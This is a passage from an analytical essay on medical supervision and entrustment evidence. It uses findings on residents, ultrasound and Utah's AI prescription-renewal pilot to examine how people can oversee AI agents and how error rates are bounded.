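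Schumacher, Sklansky and Rissmiller (2026), in *Use of entrustable professional activities for reliable overall entrustment decisions*, analysed 166,077 supervision levels that committees at 48 US paediatric programmes had assigned to 4,250 residents. Levels for six EPAs gave a G of 0.8 and levels for 12 gave 0.9, while at graduation it took 9 to 13 to reach 0.9. Each level was a committee's judgement of a collection of evidence, so these figures count the tasks considered, not the occasions on which somebody watched the resident. The levels might also agree because a committee formed one general impression of a resident and applied it to every task.

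A programme therefore can't assume that another programme's reliability figure applies to it. It needs to estimate the variances from its own trainees and raters. It also needs to check whether a published figure refers to one task or many, to G or Phi, and to single ratings or committee decisions.

### What averaging does not cure

Differences between strict and lenient raters average out if a trainee meets a fairly random mixture of them. In Minnesota's emergency clerkship, however, students hand their phone to a supervisor of their choice for a rating, so a student who always chooses generous supervisors will have a high average no matter how many supervisors give ratings.

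Whole programmes can be generous too. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Ye and colleagues of 11,691 anaesthesia residents in the United States. The study used Milestones, a national system in which programmes regularly rate residents on a list of competencies. Differences between programmes accounted for 63% to 84% of the variation in residents' starting ratings. In 88.9% of the 153 programmes, at least one resident received the same rating on all 25 competencies. Although such ratings are consistent, they are almost useless for finding a resident's weak points.

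In Taiwan, by contrast, differences between hospitals accounted for only about 2% of the total variance. The two studies used different kinds of ratings, so they don't contradict each other, but the Taiwanese result doesn't guarantee that programmes elsewhere share a standard. In Switzerland, supervisors at large programmes gave ratings half a level higher, on average, than supervisors at small ones. Tessmann and colleagues suggest that trainees at large hospitals may get more routine practice with some procedures, or that small programmes may have a culture of closer supervision.

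Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Matava and colleagues in which raters differed more in leniency than residents did in performance. The evidence that training raters to a common standard helps is mixed. Zhou and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 52 internal medicine supervisors, in which agreement was 0.40 with training and 0.43 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also cite a report that discussing the standards beforehand significantly reduced rater error. Ryan and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using designated assessors.

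Ratings may also reflect a trainee's seniority rather than their ability. Lister and colleagues' students received higher ratings as their placement went on, with significant growth on eight of the 13 tasks. The researchers treat a rise that follows the expected learning curve as evidence that the ratings are valid. Learning would produce that curve, but so would supervisors who give higher ratings in week eight than in week one because they expect students to have improved. In Taiwan, a supervisor who knows a resident's year could look up the expected level and enter it. If all supervisors did so, their ratings would agree closely and Phi would rise, even though the supervisors had learned little about the resident.

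Shared prejudice can also increase Phi, the reliability coefficient. In generalizability theory, a difference between trainees counts as real if raters agree on it, so if most supervisors underrate the same group, their bias becomes part of the trainee variance. Adding raters from the same population would make the scores more stable but no fairer.

Several large studies have found ethnic and gender gaps in the ratings of trainee doctors. Zhou and colleagues describe a study by Sun and colleagues of the Milestones ratings of 5,049 anaesthesia residents. Ratings of residents from ethnic groups underrepresented in medicine grew more slowly on all 25 competencies, and women received lower ratings than men on seven. *Intersectional Disparities in Emergency Medicine Residents’ Performance Assessments*, which covers 2,708 residents in 128 programmes, found gaps that widened over successive assessments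 and were largest for women from underrepresented ethnic groups.

The evidence of a gender gap is weaker for entrustment ratings. Matava and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in 4,467 EPA assessments at one centre. *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses* (2024) found identical average entrustment ratings for men and women. The written comments were slightly more positive about men, but when supervisors' and trainees' comments were analysed separately, the difference was significant only in the trainees' comments. Zhou and colleagues think that a more structured form may leave less room for bias. That is plausible, but a null result from a single centre can't establish it.

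A gap in ratings between groups could come from biased raters, unequal teaching or fewer chances to practise, and these call for different remedies. *Sex, Race, and Ethnicity Differences Among Residents* (2026), a study of residents with exceptionally high ratings, had no data to adjust for how harshly each programme rates. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the same supervisors' opinions.

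### Does entrustment wording make ratings more reliable?

Advocates of entrustment scales have long argued that supervisors will agree more if they are asked to rate independence. *The influence of students’ prior clinical skills and context characteristics* made this argument in 2015. Tessmann and colleagues repeat a stronger claim, that entrustment wording roughly halves the number of assessments needed with the mini-CEX, a standard form for rating a short encounter with a patient.

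Eltayar, Aref and colleagues (2022), in *Do entrustment scales make a difference in the inter-rater reliability*, compared the reliability of assessments with and without entrustment scales in an orthopaedics department in Alexandria, Egypt. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.68 and 0.81 for three assessments with entrustment scales, 0.54 for a case discussion with written descriptions of each score, and 0.27 for a case discussion that relied on personal judgement.

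The ranking favours entrustment scales, but the methods weren't compared on equal terms. Staff gave the personal-judgement scores to an earlier group of students, before being trained in assessment. They used the entrustment scales for observed clinical work and the other two methods for case discussions. The entrustment figures compare a student's scores on two occasions, whereas the case-discussion figures compare two assessors. The students' rankings on the two occasions correlated at 0.95 or more, which is hard to reconcile with the reported alpha, because a correlation that high would normally go with an alpha close to 1. The entrustment group also had only 33 students, so the study is weak evidence.

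Larger datasets offer little support. Ryan and colleagues studied assessments of EPAs, and 60 assessments were still needed in a typical analysis. The choice of scale had no consistent association with reliability. According to Zhou and colleagues, a University of Toronto anaesthesia tool that uses global ratings of performance reached a reliability of 0.70 with ten observations. Swiss trainees needed a similar number, 12, with an entrustment scale, though differences between the trainees make the comparison rough. Many developers haven't checked their instruments, or at least don't report doing so. In *Entrustable professional activities in medical education*, a 2026 systematic review, only 12.8% of the studies mentioned any effort to validate the assessment tools.

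Entrustment ratings may still be easier for a committee to act on, but whether supervisors also agree more when they use them remains unproven.

### Why no US pilot school was ready to act on its ratings

In 2014 the Association of American Medical Colleges listed 13 core entrustable professional activities that new doctors should be able to perform under indirect supervision on their first day of residency. Ten medical schools then spent seven years testing whether they could teach and assess these tasks. *Core Entrustable Professional Activities for Entering Residency* (Amiel, Ryan and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the pilot ended in 2021, none of the schools was ready to use entrustment decisions for promotion or graduation.

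Six of the schools had made mock decisions, with no consequences for the students. Trained faculty groups considered 4,948 sets of evidence on 773 students, each about one student and one task. They decided that the student was ready in 50% of cases, progressing but not ready in 26%, and not progressing in 4%. In the remaining 20% they couldn't decide because of limitations in the data.

The results varied greatly between tasks. The groups considered 77% of students ready to present a case orally and 69% ready to take a history and examine a patient. They considered only 3% ready to recognise and begin treating an urgent case, one student in 302 ready to obtain informed consent, and none of 252 ready to identify failures in the hospital's systems. Hospitals typically reserve these last tasks for qualified doctors, so students had few chances to practise them and supervisors had little to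 observe. The low figures therefore don't show that students would have done the tasks badly.

Assessments were scarce even for common tasks. Brown, Moeller and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Entrustment Decision-Making Outcomes of the Core Entrustable Professional Activities Pilot, 2019-2020*, compared two graduating classes at four of the schools. The share of decisions for which a group had at least four workplace assessments rose from 19.9% to 42.1%. Four is far below the median of 60 that Ryan and colleagues reported for a Phi of 0.70.

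The faculty groups often declared students ready on the basis of few workplace assessments. For history-taking and examination, they passed 250 of the 390 students who had three or fewer. They could also draw on other evidence, such as end-of-placement reports, so they weren't necessarily guessing. But Brown and colleagues suggest that faculty may have gone back to presuming readiness as they got used to the process. Overall, the proportion of "ready" decisions rose from 43.4% in 2019 to 60.1% in 2020. Better teaching, fuller records or more generous groups could each have contributed, but the data aren't enough to separate their effects.

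The groups also rated students' general trustworthiness. Amiel and colleagues report that, of 741 students, the groups found consistent evidence of trustworthiness for 56%. For another 32%, they had seen no cause for concern but had little information. A committee that treats both kinds of student alike counts a lack of information as evidence of trustworthiness.

*Entrustable professional activities as a training and assessment framework* (Encandela, Shaull and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with teams from nine of the ten schools about what had gone wrong. The teams had realised early on that they were unlikely to collect enough assessments of each task for high-stakes decisions. Most struggled to bring the data together in a usable form, and staff at one school spent more than 400 hours cleaning and reorganising it. The teams also worried that busy supervisors would fill in the forms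 without much thought if they felt the forms weren't worth the time. Requiring more assessments could then make each one less informative.

The schools were cautious partly because they had agreed during the pilot that formal decisions would be premature. A separate paediatrics programme did advance students partly on the basis of core EPAs, but it took only about four students a year at each of four schools, according to Brown and colleagues. Doing the same for entire classes was difficult.

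The University of Minnesota, which was not one of the ten, now uses trained committees to make entrustment decisions for its students. Lister and colleagues explain that these committees combine assessments from all the required clerkships and cannot entrust a student based on one clerkship alone. The committees can therefore draw on more raters and settings, but Lister and colleagues don't examine whether the students they approve later treat patients more safely.

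## Do entrustment and supervision make patients safer?

Supervisors may agree about a trainee and still be wrong about how safe that trainee's patients will be. Researchers have therefore compared the ratings doctors received as residents with the outcomes of patients they treated later. Others have studied whether patients do better when senior doctors supervise more closely, which could be true even if the ratings didn't predict outcomes.

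### Do ratings predict how doctors perform later?

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 doctors who finished training between 2016 and 2018 and went on to treat patients on hospital wards. They had each doctor's Milestones ratings, which training programmes gave at the end of residency, and score on the certification exam in internal medicine. The outcomes came from 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

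The ratings predicted none of the outcomes, which included deaths, readmissions and length of stay. Patients of highly rated doctors had a 2.7% higher death rate within seven days than patients of low-rated doctors, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. Exam scores did predict deaths. The seven-day death rate was 8.0% lower for patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores than for patients of those in the bottom quarter, with an interval from 3.1% to 13.0% lower. Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, that is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Even the programmes' ratings of medical knowledge, which the exam tests, showed no link with outcomes.

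The contrast is weaker than it looks, because both intervals include a 4% lower death rate. Ratings also depend heavily on which programme gives them, as the anaesthesia data showed, and mixing strict and generous programmes could hide a real link. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs the exam, was less cautious and told readers in *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) that they could "draw a straight line" from good exam results to good patient outcomes. But doctors with high scores may differ from their colleagues in other ways that help patients.

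Studies of surgeons have produced mixed results. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them, including a study by Kendrick and colleagues of 701 general surgeons and 12,400 high-risk operations from their first two years of practice. Patients had complications in 23% of operations by surgeons whose programmes had rated them proficient and 22% of operations by the others. The death rate was 5% in both groups. A later study by Wirtalla and colleagues used machine learning to look for patterns across two years of ratings and found some that were associated with deaths and complications. Searching through many possible patterns makes a chance result more likely, so that finding needs repeating on new surgeons.

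Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, had more success with vascular surgeons. They linked the ratings that 327 surgeons received six months before graduation to 4,213 repairs of a bulging aorta, the body's main artery. About one in ten repairs led to a major complication. Because some programmes rate more strictly than others, they compared each surgeon's rating with their own programme's average.

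In programmes with an average rating of 3.50 on the five-point scale, a rating one point lower was associated with twice the odds of a major complication. At an average of 3.75 the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant, and at 4.00 it had almost disappeared. Three quarters of the programmes averaged 3.77 or more, so for most of them the study gives no good evidence that ratings predict complications. Smith and colleagues suggest that programmes with lower averages may be more wary of grade inflation and use more of the scale. They also point out that ratings have a practical advantage over certification, because doctors are certified after training ends, when it is too late to keep a weak trainee under supervision.

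Ratings of doctors seem to predict patient satisfaction more consistently than patient survival. Chen, Mylod and colleagues compared 1,349 doctors' ratings for communication and professionalism with 87,885 patient surveys from the doctors' first year of practice. Doctors with high communication ratings received the best possible overall score from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for doctors with low ratings. Ratings might predict satisfaction better because supervisors and patients can both see whether a doctor listens, while a missed diagnosis is harder to see.

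In anaesthesia, ratings barely predict exam results either. Zhou and colleagues describe a study of 1,849 residents in which average Milestones ratings correlated with certification exam scores at only 0.11 to 0.14, so the ratings account for at most about 2% of the variation in scores.

Milestones describe general competencies, and less research has tested whether entrustment levels for particular tasks predict anything. Harrison, Nobleza and colleagues (2026), in *Education Research*, tested 28 nurse practitioners and physician assistants in neurological intensive care at five US hospitals. Supervisors first rated how far they would entrust each person with the relevant tasks. Each participant then managed two simulated emergencies on a manikin, such as dangerous pressure in the skull after a head injury. Raters scored video recordings of the simulations against a list of 43 actions.

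Physicians' entrustment ratings correlated with performance at 0.57. Seventeen of the participants were also rated by a senior nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and those ratings correlated with performance at −0.02. With only 17 people, the second correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, but if the difference is real, the value of an entrustment rating depends a great deal on who gives it. The people who scored the recordings had also given entrustment ratings, so their opinion of a participant may have influenced the score. The physicians' ratings correlated even more strongly with participants' months of experience, at 0.85, which may mean that the physicians recognised skill or that they knew who had been there longest.

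### Does a senior doctor on the ward round prevent errors?

Hospitals can supervise trainees closely without rating them. The best test of whether close supervision helps is a randomised trial by Finn and colleagues (2018) on the general medical wards of a large teaching hospital. In random order, 22 attendings, the senior doctors responsible for the patients, each spent one period joining the residents' daily rounds of patients already in the hospital and another period only being available. Because every attending worked both ways, differences in skill between attendings couldn't explain the result.

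The trial covered 1,259 patients. Residents' teams made 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days when the attending joined the round and 107.6 when the attending did not. This 15% difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21). A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range from about a third fewer errors with the attending present to a tenth more. The data are therefore too imprecise to support the conclusion of Ciarkowski, a hospital physician who summarised the trial for colleagues, that the attending's presence "does not improve patient safety". But they make a very large benefit unlikely, at least in this hospital, which Ciarkowski notes already emphasised residents' autonomy.

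The attendings thought their presence helped. All of them rated the quality of care highly when they had joined the rounds, compared with 80% when they had not. They may have been right, since the error rate fell somewhat, but a supervisor's sense of having been useful is weak evidence. Likewise, users may feel safer because an AI agent asks for their approval, but that feeling is weak evidence that they are safer.

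The trial compared close supervision with looser supervision, both by competent supervisors. It didn't test the effect of having no supervisor or an incompetent one.

Systematic reviews cover more studies, but the studies are weaker. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* found ten studies that compared residents in different years of training, and in six of them the senior residents' patients had better outcomes or were more satisfied. That supports giving junior residents more supervision, though it doesn't test whether supervision closes the gap. Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor (2017), in *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care*, take it as established that supervision improves patient safety. Supervision is a standard part of training in psychotherapy, but Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025), in *The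 effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, still describe the research as limited.

### What happens when residents operate more independently?

Studies of surgery cover far more cases, mostly from the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). VA records show whether the attending was scrubbed, meaning washed and gowned and so able to take over at once. In *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022) paired each of 137,749 operations that residents performed without a scrubbed attending with a similar operation that a resident and an attending did together, matched on the procedure, the year, and the patient's age and health, among other things. Death within 30 days was about equally common in both groups (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.97 to 1.11, where 1 means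 no difference).

A second VA study matched 11,181 general surgery cases in the same way. *Senior-level residents can perform general surgery cases safely without attending surgeons* (Mathias, 2023) reports that 7% of patients had complications and 1% died, whether or not the attending had scrubbed in.

Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon*, analysed similar VA records and found that when residents operated without a scrubbed attending, the attending was still in the operating theatre in 91% of cases and was nearby and available in the rest. On the scale from section 2, most of these residents were at level 2, under direct supervision, and the others were at level 3.

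The attendings also chose easier operations to leave to residents. Kashner and colleagues found that the operations without a scrubbed attending were less complex and were done on slightly healthier patients by slightly more senior residents. Deaths were therefore less common in that group, at 1.2% against 1.5% with a scrubbed attending, and the difference doesn't show that scrubbing in raises the risk of death.

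An invented example shows how much such choices can mislead. Suppose attendings scrub in for all the difficult operations, where 20 patients in 1,000 die with their help and 23 would die without it. They leave the easy operations to residents, and 10 patients in 1,000 die in those whether or not an attending scrubs in. In the raw figures, residents look twice as safe. A study that matched the easy operations with similar ones would correctly find that scrubbing in makes no difference to them. But if a hospital therefore left the difficult operations to residents too, three more patients would die per 1,000 difficult operations.

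Kashner and colleagues tried to estimate that missing figure with a statistical model of all 862,425 teaching operations in their sample. They estimated that if the attendings who scrubbed in had stayed out, there would have been about two more deaths per 1,000 operations, on top of the 14.5 that occurred. The interval runs from almost none to just over four. The estimate depends on the model correcting for every important difference between operations with and without a scrubbed-in attending, including differences the records don't capture. In urology, the model instead linked attendings scrubbing in to more deaths. This is more likely to reflect uncorrected differences between patients than harm from the attending.

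So the VA studies don't contradict each other. Attendings may have recognised which operations they weren't needed for and made themselves available for the rest. If so, independence was safe largely because of the supervisors' judgement, but Kashner and colleagues had no data on how skilled the attendings were as surgeons or supervisors.

British data on hip fractures show the same selection more clearly. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,309 operations by residents with a consultant in the theatre and 3,056 by residents without one. Death rates over four months were about the same after adjustment for the patients' health. But 3.3% of patients in the supervised group needed another operation, compared with 1.7% in the unsupervised group, and 5.0% had acute kidney injury, compared with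 1.8%.

Consultant supervision is unlikely to cause kidney injury. More of the supervised patients had kidney failure beforehand, 9.3% against 6.1%, and more were severely ill in general. The gap in outcomes remained after Goh and colleagues adjusted for known risks, which suggests that consultants were responding to signs of frailty not recorded in the data. They attribute the result to case selection, and conclude that residents can safely operate independently on suitable patients, but warn against leaving all residents unsupervised.

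Residents usually have to earn this independence. In the hospital described in *Resident autonomy in orthopedic trauma*, residents could operate alone only from their fourth year, after national exams, consistently good evaluations and a course in surgical principles. An attending reviewed every plan beforehand and stayed on call. Good results under such rules are evidence for the whole arrangement, so a hospital that kept the independence but dropped the rules couldn't expect the same results.

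An agent's user often can't choose cases like this. The owner of the small firm could let the agent handle simple entries alone and hold back the difficult ones, but would need to know which are difficult. A developer who studies usage logs will face the same statistical problem as the surgeons. If users mostly leave agents unattended on easy jobs, unattended jobs will have fewer failures even when supervision helps.

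### Why medicine grants independence despite the risk

Trainees have to practise making decisions to become competent, so medical educators resist supervising everybody closely, even if closer supervision might save some lives and rarely harms patients. A surgeon who has always had an attending ready to take over may first handle a serious complication alone on their first day as a consultant.

Residents have been operating independently less often. Kashner and colleagues found that residents did about 19% of their VA operations without a scrubbed attending in 2005 and 11% in 2018, although the share jumped briefly in 2016. Many surgical educators worry that graduates are unprepared. MDedge reported on a study in which supervisors rated 77% of fifth-year residents competent at the core procedures of general surgery. In the last six months of training, the figure was 96% for removing an appendix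 but only 71% for removing part of the colon. Supervisors' ratings have weaknesses, but these came from the people who would otherwise have kept those residents under supervision.

The argument rests on the benefit to future patients, and it can be strong. Suppose a resident does 100 operations without a scrubbed attending. At the estimated rate of two extra deaths per 1,000 operations, the expected result is 0.2 extra deaths. If the surgeon then performs 5,000 operations in a career, the experience has to prevent only one death per 25,000 operations to offset that. However, the patients who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit, which is one reason to tell patients who their surgeon will be, as the orthopaedic hospital did.

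The weak point in the case for independence is the claim that it teaches what supervised practice can't. In the trial of ward rounds, interns spoke for 55 minutes when the attending was there and 64 when the attending was not. Only 58% of the more senior residents felt autonomous with the attending present, compared with 97% without. Speaking more and feeling autonomous may help residents learn, but the trial didn't measure whether they became better doctors. Smith and colleagues found that vascular surgeons with more recorded operations had fewer major complications. This is consistent with practice improving skill, but better surgeons may also attract more patients, and the finding doesn't separate independent practice from supervised practice.

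### Does the training argument apply to AI agents?

Letting an agent work alone doesn't usually make it more skilful. The agent may save a user's corrections as notes and learn from them, for example, that a particular supplier's invoices belong under travel. But the underlying model normally stays the same until its developer trains or replaces it. Patil and colleagues made a similar point when they distinguished AI tools from medical trainees. If working alone won't improve the agent, the user has to justify its independence by what it saves now, such as time or money.

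Giving agents independence might benefit future users, because developers can train later versions on records of the agents' work. But this argument is weaker than it is in medicine. Each surgeon has to learn the skill separately, and much of it still has to be learned on real patients. A developer can test an agent on copies of files or invented accounts, where mistakes harm nobody, and every copy of the agent benefits from what the developer learns. Simulations leave things out, though, so agents will sometimes meet problems in real use that didn't come up in testing. That is a reason to run some real-world trials, supervised by people who can recognise the problems. If a developer trains a model on approvals from users who miss most errors, the model may learn to repeat those errors.

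The user, however, might learn to supervise. In a hospital, learning is a reason to loosen supervision because the trainee does the work. With an agent, the user may be the one who needs practice, which is a reason to keep the user involved, especially since people may lose skills they hand over to AI.

Users learn little from approving work unless they find out which approvals were wrong. That may be why experience with agentic tools made no detectable difference in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The firm's owner could approve the agent's entries for a month and then review them with the accountant, who would point out mistakes such as recording an entire loan repayment as an expense. After a few months of this, the owner might catch that mistake unaided. In the meantime, the accountant's check would protect the books, much as an attending protects a patient while a resident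 learns.

Whether this is worth the trouble depends on the user. A trainee surgeon needs the skill for their career. The owner may want only a correct tax return, and it may be cheaper and safer to pay the accountant to keep checking. A bookkeeper who will oversee the agent for years has much more reason to learn than the owner does.

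## What happens when the supervisor knows less than the one supervised?

Senior hospital doctors, like the firm's owner, sometimes approve work they can't judge well. The clearest case is bedside ultrasound, in which a doctor scans a patient on the ward and acts on the image straight away. Many residency programmes have started teaching it in recent years, so residents may know more about it than the attending who supervises them.

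### The ultrasound gap

At one teaching hospital, experienced ultrasound teachers wrote a 15-question test on bedside scanning and emailed it to 180 residents and 97 attendings. Residents averaged 55.6%, while the attendings who supervise them averaged 45.3%. First-year residents scored 45.5% and senior residents 61.7%. Attendings' scores fell with experience, from 59.3% for those with up to three years to 51.6% for four to six years, 33.3% for seven to ten, and 23.6% for more than ten, probably because the longest-serving had trained before programmes taught the subject.

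The exact figures deserve little weight. Only 58 residents (32%) and 41 attendings (42%) took the test, and those who volunteered may differ from those who didn't. The attendings were split into four experience groups averaging about ten people, and each question was worth almost seven percentage points. The 95% interval for the overall gap between residents and attendings runs from 0.3 to 20.3 points. The reported P value of 0.022 matches that interval only if the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The evidence for differences between experience levels is much stronger (P < 0.001).

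Test-takers were told to answer "not sure" instead of guessing, so an attending could score 23.6% either by getting most questions wrong or by answering "not sure" to most of them. The attending who answers "not sure" is the safer supervisor, because someone who knows they can't read a scan can ask for help. The test also didn't measure catch rate, which would have required showing attendings some residents' scans that contained mistakes.

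Attendings did significantly worse than residents on basic knowledge, reading images and understanding the technique's limits, but apparently not on using a scan in the patient's care. Like the owner who knows who the laptop was for, they had useful knowledge of a different kind. Even the senior residents missed more than a third of the questions, so they still needed somebody to check their scans.

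### Judging a scan without being able to do one

The obvious remedy is to train the attendings, but few finish. In recent studies of courses at well-resourced hospitals, only 3% to 13% of participants completed the required collection of images and went on to scan independently. Just over half of internal medicine programmes either let residents act on scans without direct supervision or have no policy on whether they may.

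Some educators therefore propose teaching attendings to judge scans but not to perform them. Deciding whether a scan was needed, what it shows and what to do about it doesn't require the manual skill of holding the probe, which takes long practice. Attendings already work this way with electrocardiograms, which most of them interpret but don't record. A more modest version gives attendings a short list of questions for each use of ultrasound, covering the resident's knowledge, anything about the patient that could make the scan misleading, and whether the result fits the other evidence.

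In one of the educators' teaching cases, a resident scans a breathless man's lungs, sees bright vertical streaks called B-lines, and wants to treat him for heart failure. The attending asks what else causes B-lines. The resident names only fluid in the lungs, but the patient has a scarring lung disease that can cause them too. His cough and raised white cell count could also indicate pneumonia. The attending delays the treatment and orders more tests, without having interpreted the image.

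The method depends on what the resident reports. A resident who has mistaken the aorta for the large vein beside it may sincerely describe seeing that vein join the heart, and the attending would have no reason to object. The educators who propose the questions say that more research is needed on how the questions affect patients. Questions about knowledge would be even less reliable with an AI agent, because a language model can usually give a good textbook account of a step it has carried out badly. Questions whose answers the user can check elsewhere are more useful. The firm's owner can't judge the agent's explanation of how to treat a loan repayment, but can ask which bank statement it used and look at that statement.

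A hospital can also send the images to an expert. This supplies the missing competence, but most experts aren't available immediately and usually review the images well after the resident and attending have acted. Their comments may help later patients, but to protect the current one, the hospital would have to delay the decision or have an expert on call.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Unlike an attending physician who can't read a scan, a patient who wants more blood pressure tablets usually lacks medical training and can't tell whether another three months of them would be safe. Mello (2026) points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many patients struggle to reach or afford a doctor for a renewal, although many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time.

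In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. State law reserves this task for licensed professionals, but the state agreed not to enforce parts of that law as long as Doctronic follows a contract, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Both sides signed the contract in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

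Under the agreement, the agent confirms the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and compares it with a national database of prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

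In the terms of Feng and colleagues, the patient is a consultant, who supplies facts that nobody else has, such as whether the tablets cause dizziness. But the patient doesn't approve the medical decision. The agreement gives that job to outside reviewers, whose involvement shrinks as the pilot proceeds:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to a pharmacy |
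| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the agent has made it |
| Three | All later patients | A sample of 5–10% of renewals each month |

Pharmacists provide another check in every phase. They can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can also ask for a human review at any point.

News reports disagree about the first threshold. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, while Mello says the threshold is the first 250 patients. The signed agreement supports Mello, since it specifies the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and its review rules don't mention drug classes. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a similar threshold of 250 requests for a second pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions.

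Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes, so a separate threshold for each would have required more than 2,000 reviews before the agent worked without prior approval in all of them. With one overall threshold, physicians might see very few cases of a risky class. If ten of the 250 patients took blood thinners and the agent handled all ten correctly, its true error rate with those drugs could still be as high as 26%.

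The agreement also lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no pass mark. State officials have to decide whether the results are good enough, so 250 cases is a minimum, much like the minimum number of procedures some hospitals require of trainees.

### The first results and who produced them

In May 2026, the state published figures for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician then reviewed these cases. At least one physician found renewal appropriate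 in 97% of the cases where the agent had recommended it.

The agent referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. Physicians considered the referral right in 69% of these cases and overcautious in 31%. So out of 1,000 requests, the agent would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would approve about 655 of them, and about 22 would get neither physician's approval. Of the 280 referred cases, about 87 would not have needed a doctor.

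Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. They may have reviewed honestly, but they have an interest in the pilot's success. Fierce Healthcare also describes the sample as small. The agreement protects Doctronic's doctors from professional discipline for being the named prescriber on the agent's renewals, although patients can still sue the company. Utah has since begun an independent evaluation, according to the state's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board.

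Another limitation would remain even with independent reviewers, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full medical record may contain but the prescription database doesn't reliably show, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking antidepressants, a recent pregnancy, and a specialist's note stopping the drug. If the patient doesn't mention such a fact and the agent doesn't ask, the physician will see what looks like a sound case for renewal and agree with a mistake.

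The memorandum admits that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But it says that many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record, for example when a covering doctor works through a queue of requests, and that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It therefore recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment. It says Doctronic should record the reasons of those who decline, but not refuse them a renewal. That may well be fair to patients with no better option, but without a full record even the most competent reviewer cannot catch some errors.

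### What 250 correct renewals would prove

Suppose physicians had reviewed 250 renewals and found nothing wrong with any of them. The true error rate could still be above zero, because an agent that rarely errs will often get through 250 cases without a mistake. If the error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of 250 correct renewals in a row is (1 − p)^250. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

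(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%

Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of the limit. At an error rate of 1.2%, the agent would make 1,200 wrong renewals in every 100,000. If physicians also found no errors among the next 1,000, the limit would fall to about 0.24%. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 correct renewals in a row.

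The real limit is higher, partly because the threshold is a number of patients and the agent recommended renewal in only 72% of cases. At that rate, 250 patients with one request each would provide 180 recommended renewals, which raises the limit on wrong renewals to about 1.7%. The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications, given how many referrals physicians found overcautious. That change could be sensible, but the earlier reviews would then be of a more cautious agent than the one in use.

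A state that relies on outside reviewers needs to know what share of errors they catch, just as it would with users. If reviewers catch only half of the wrong renewals, then even when they have found none, the rate of errors they would catch is probably below 1.2%, but the true error rate could be about 2.4%. If they catch only a quarter, the true rate could be about 4.8%.

### What disagreement does to the threshold

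In fact, physicians questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, which would be about 23 cases out of 250. If all 23 were errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 13%. If only those that neither physician approved were errors, there would be seven or eight, and the limit would be between 5% and 6%. If every dispute was a cautious doctor asking for an unnecessary test, there would be no errors, and the limit would go back to 1.2%. The limit therefore varies about tenfold depending on what counts as an error.

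Disagreement among physicians also hides real errors. Suppose physicians would question 8% of good renewals because they differ in how much information they want. In 250 good renewals, they would raise about 20 objections. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would add two or three more. Officials couldn't distinguish these from ordinary variation by looking at the total, so they would have to investigate each case.

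At Doctronic, a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and a renewal counted toward the 97% figure if either physician approved it. The second review could therefore only raise the agreement rate. Any renewal that the first physician wrongly approved still counted as appropriate.

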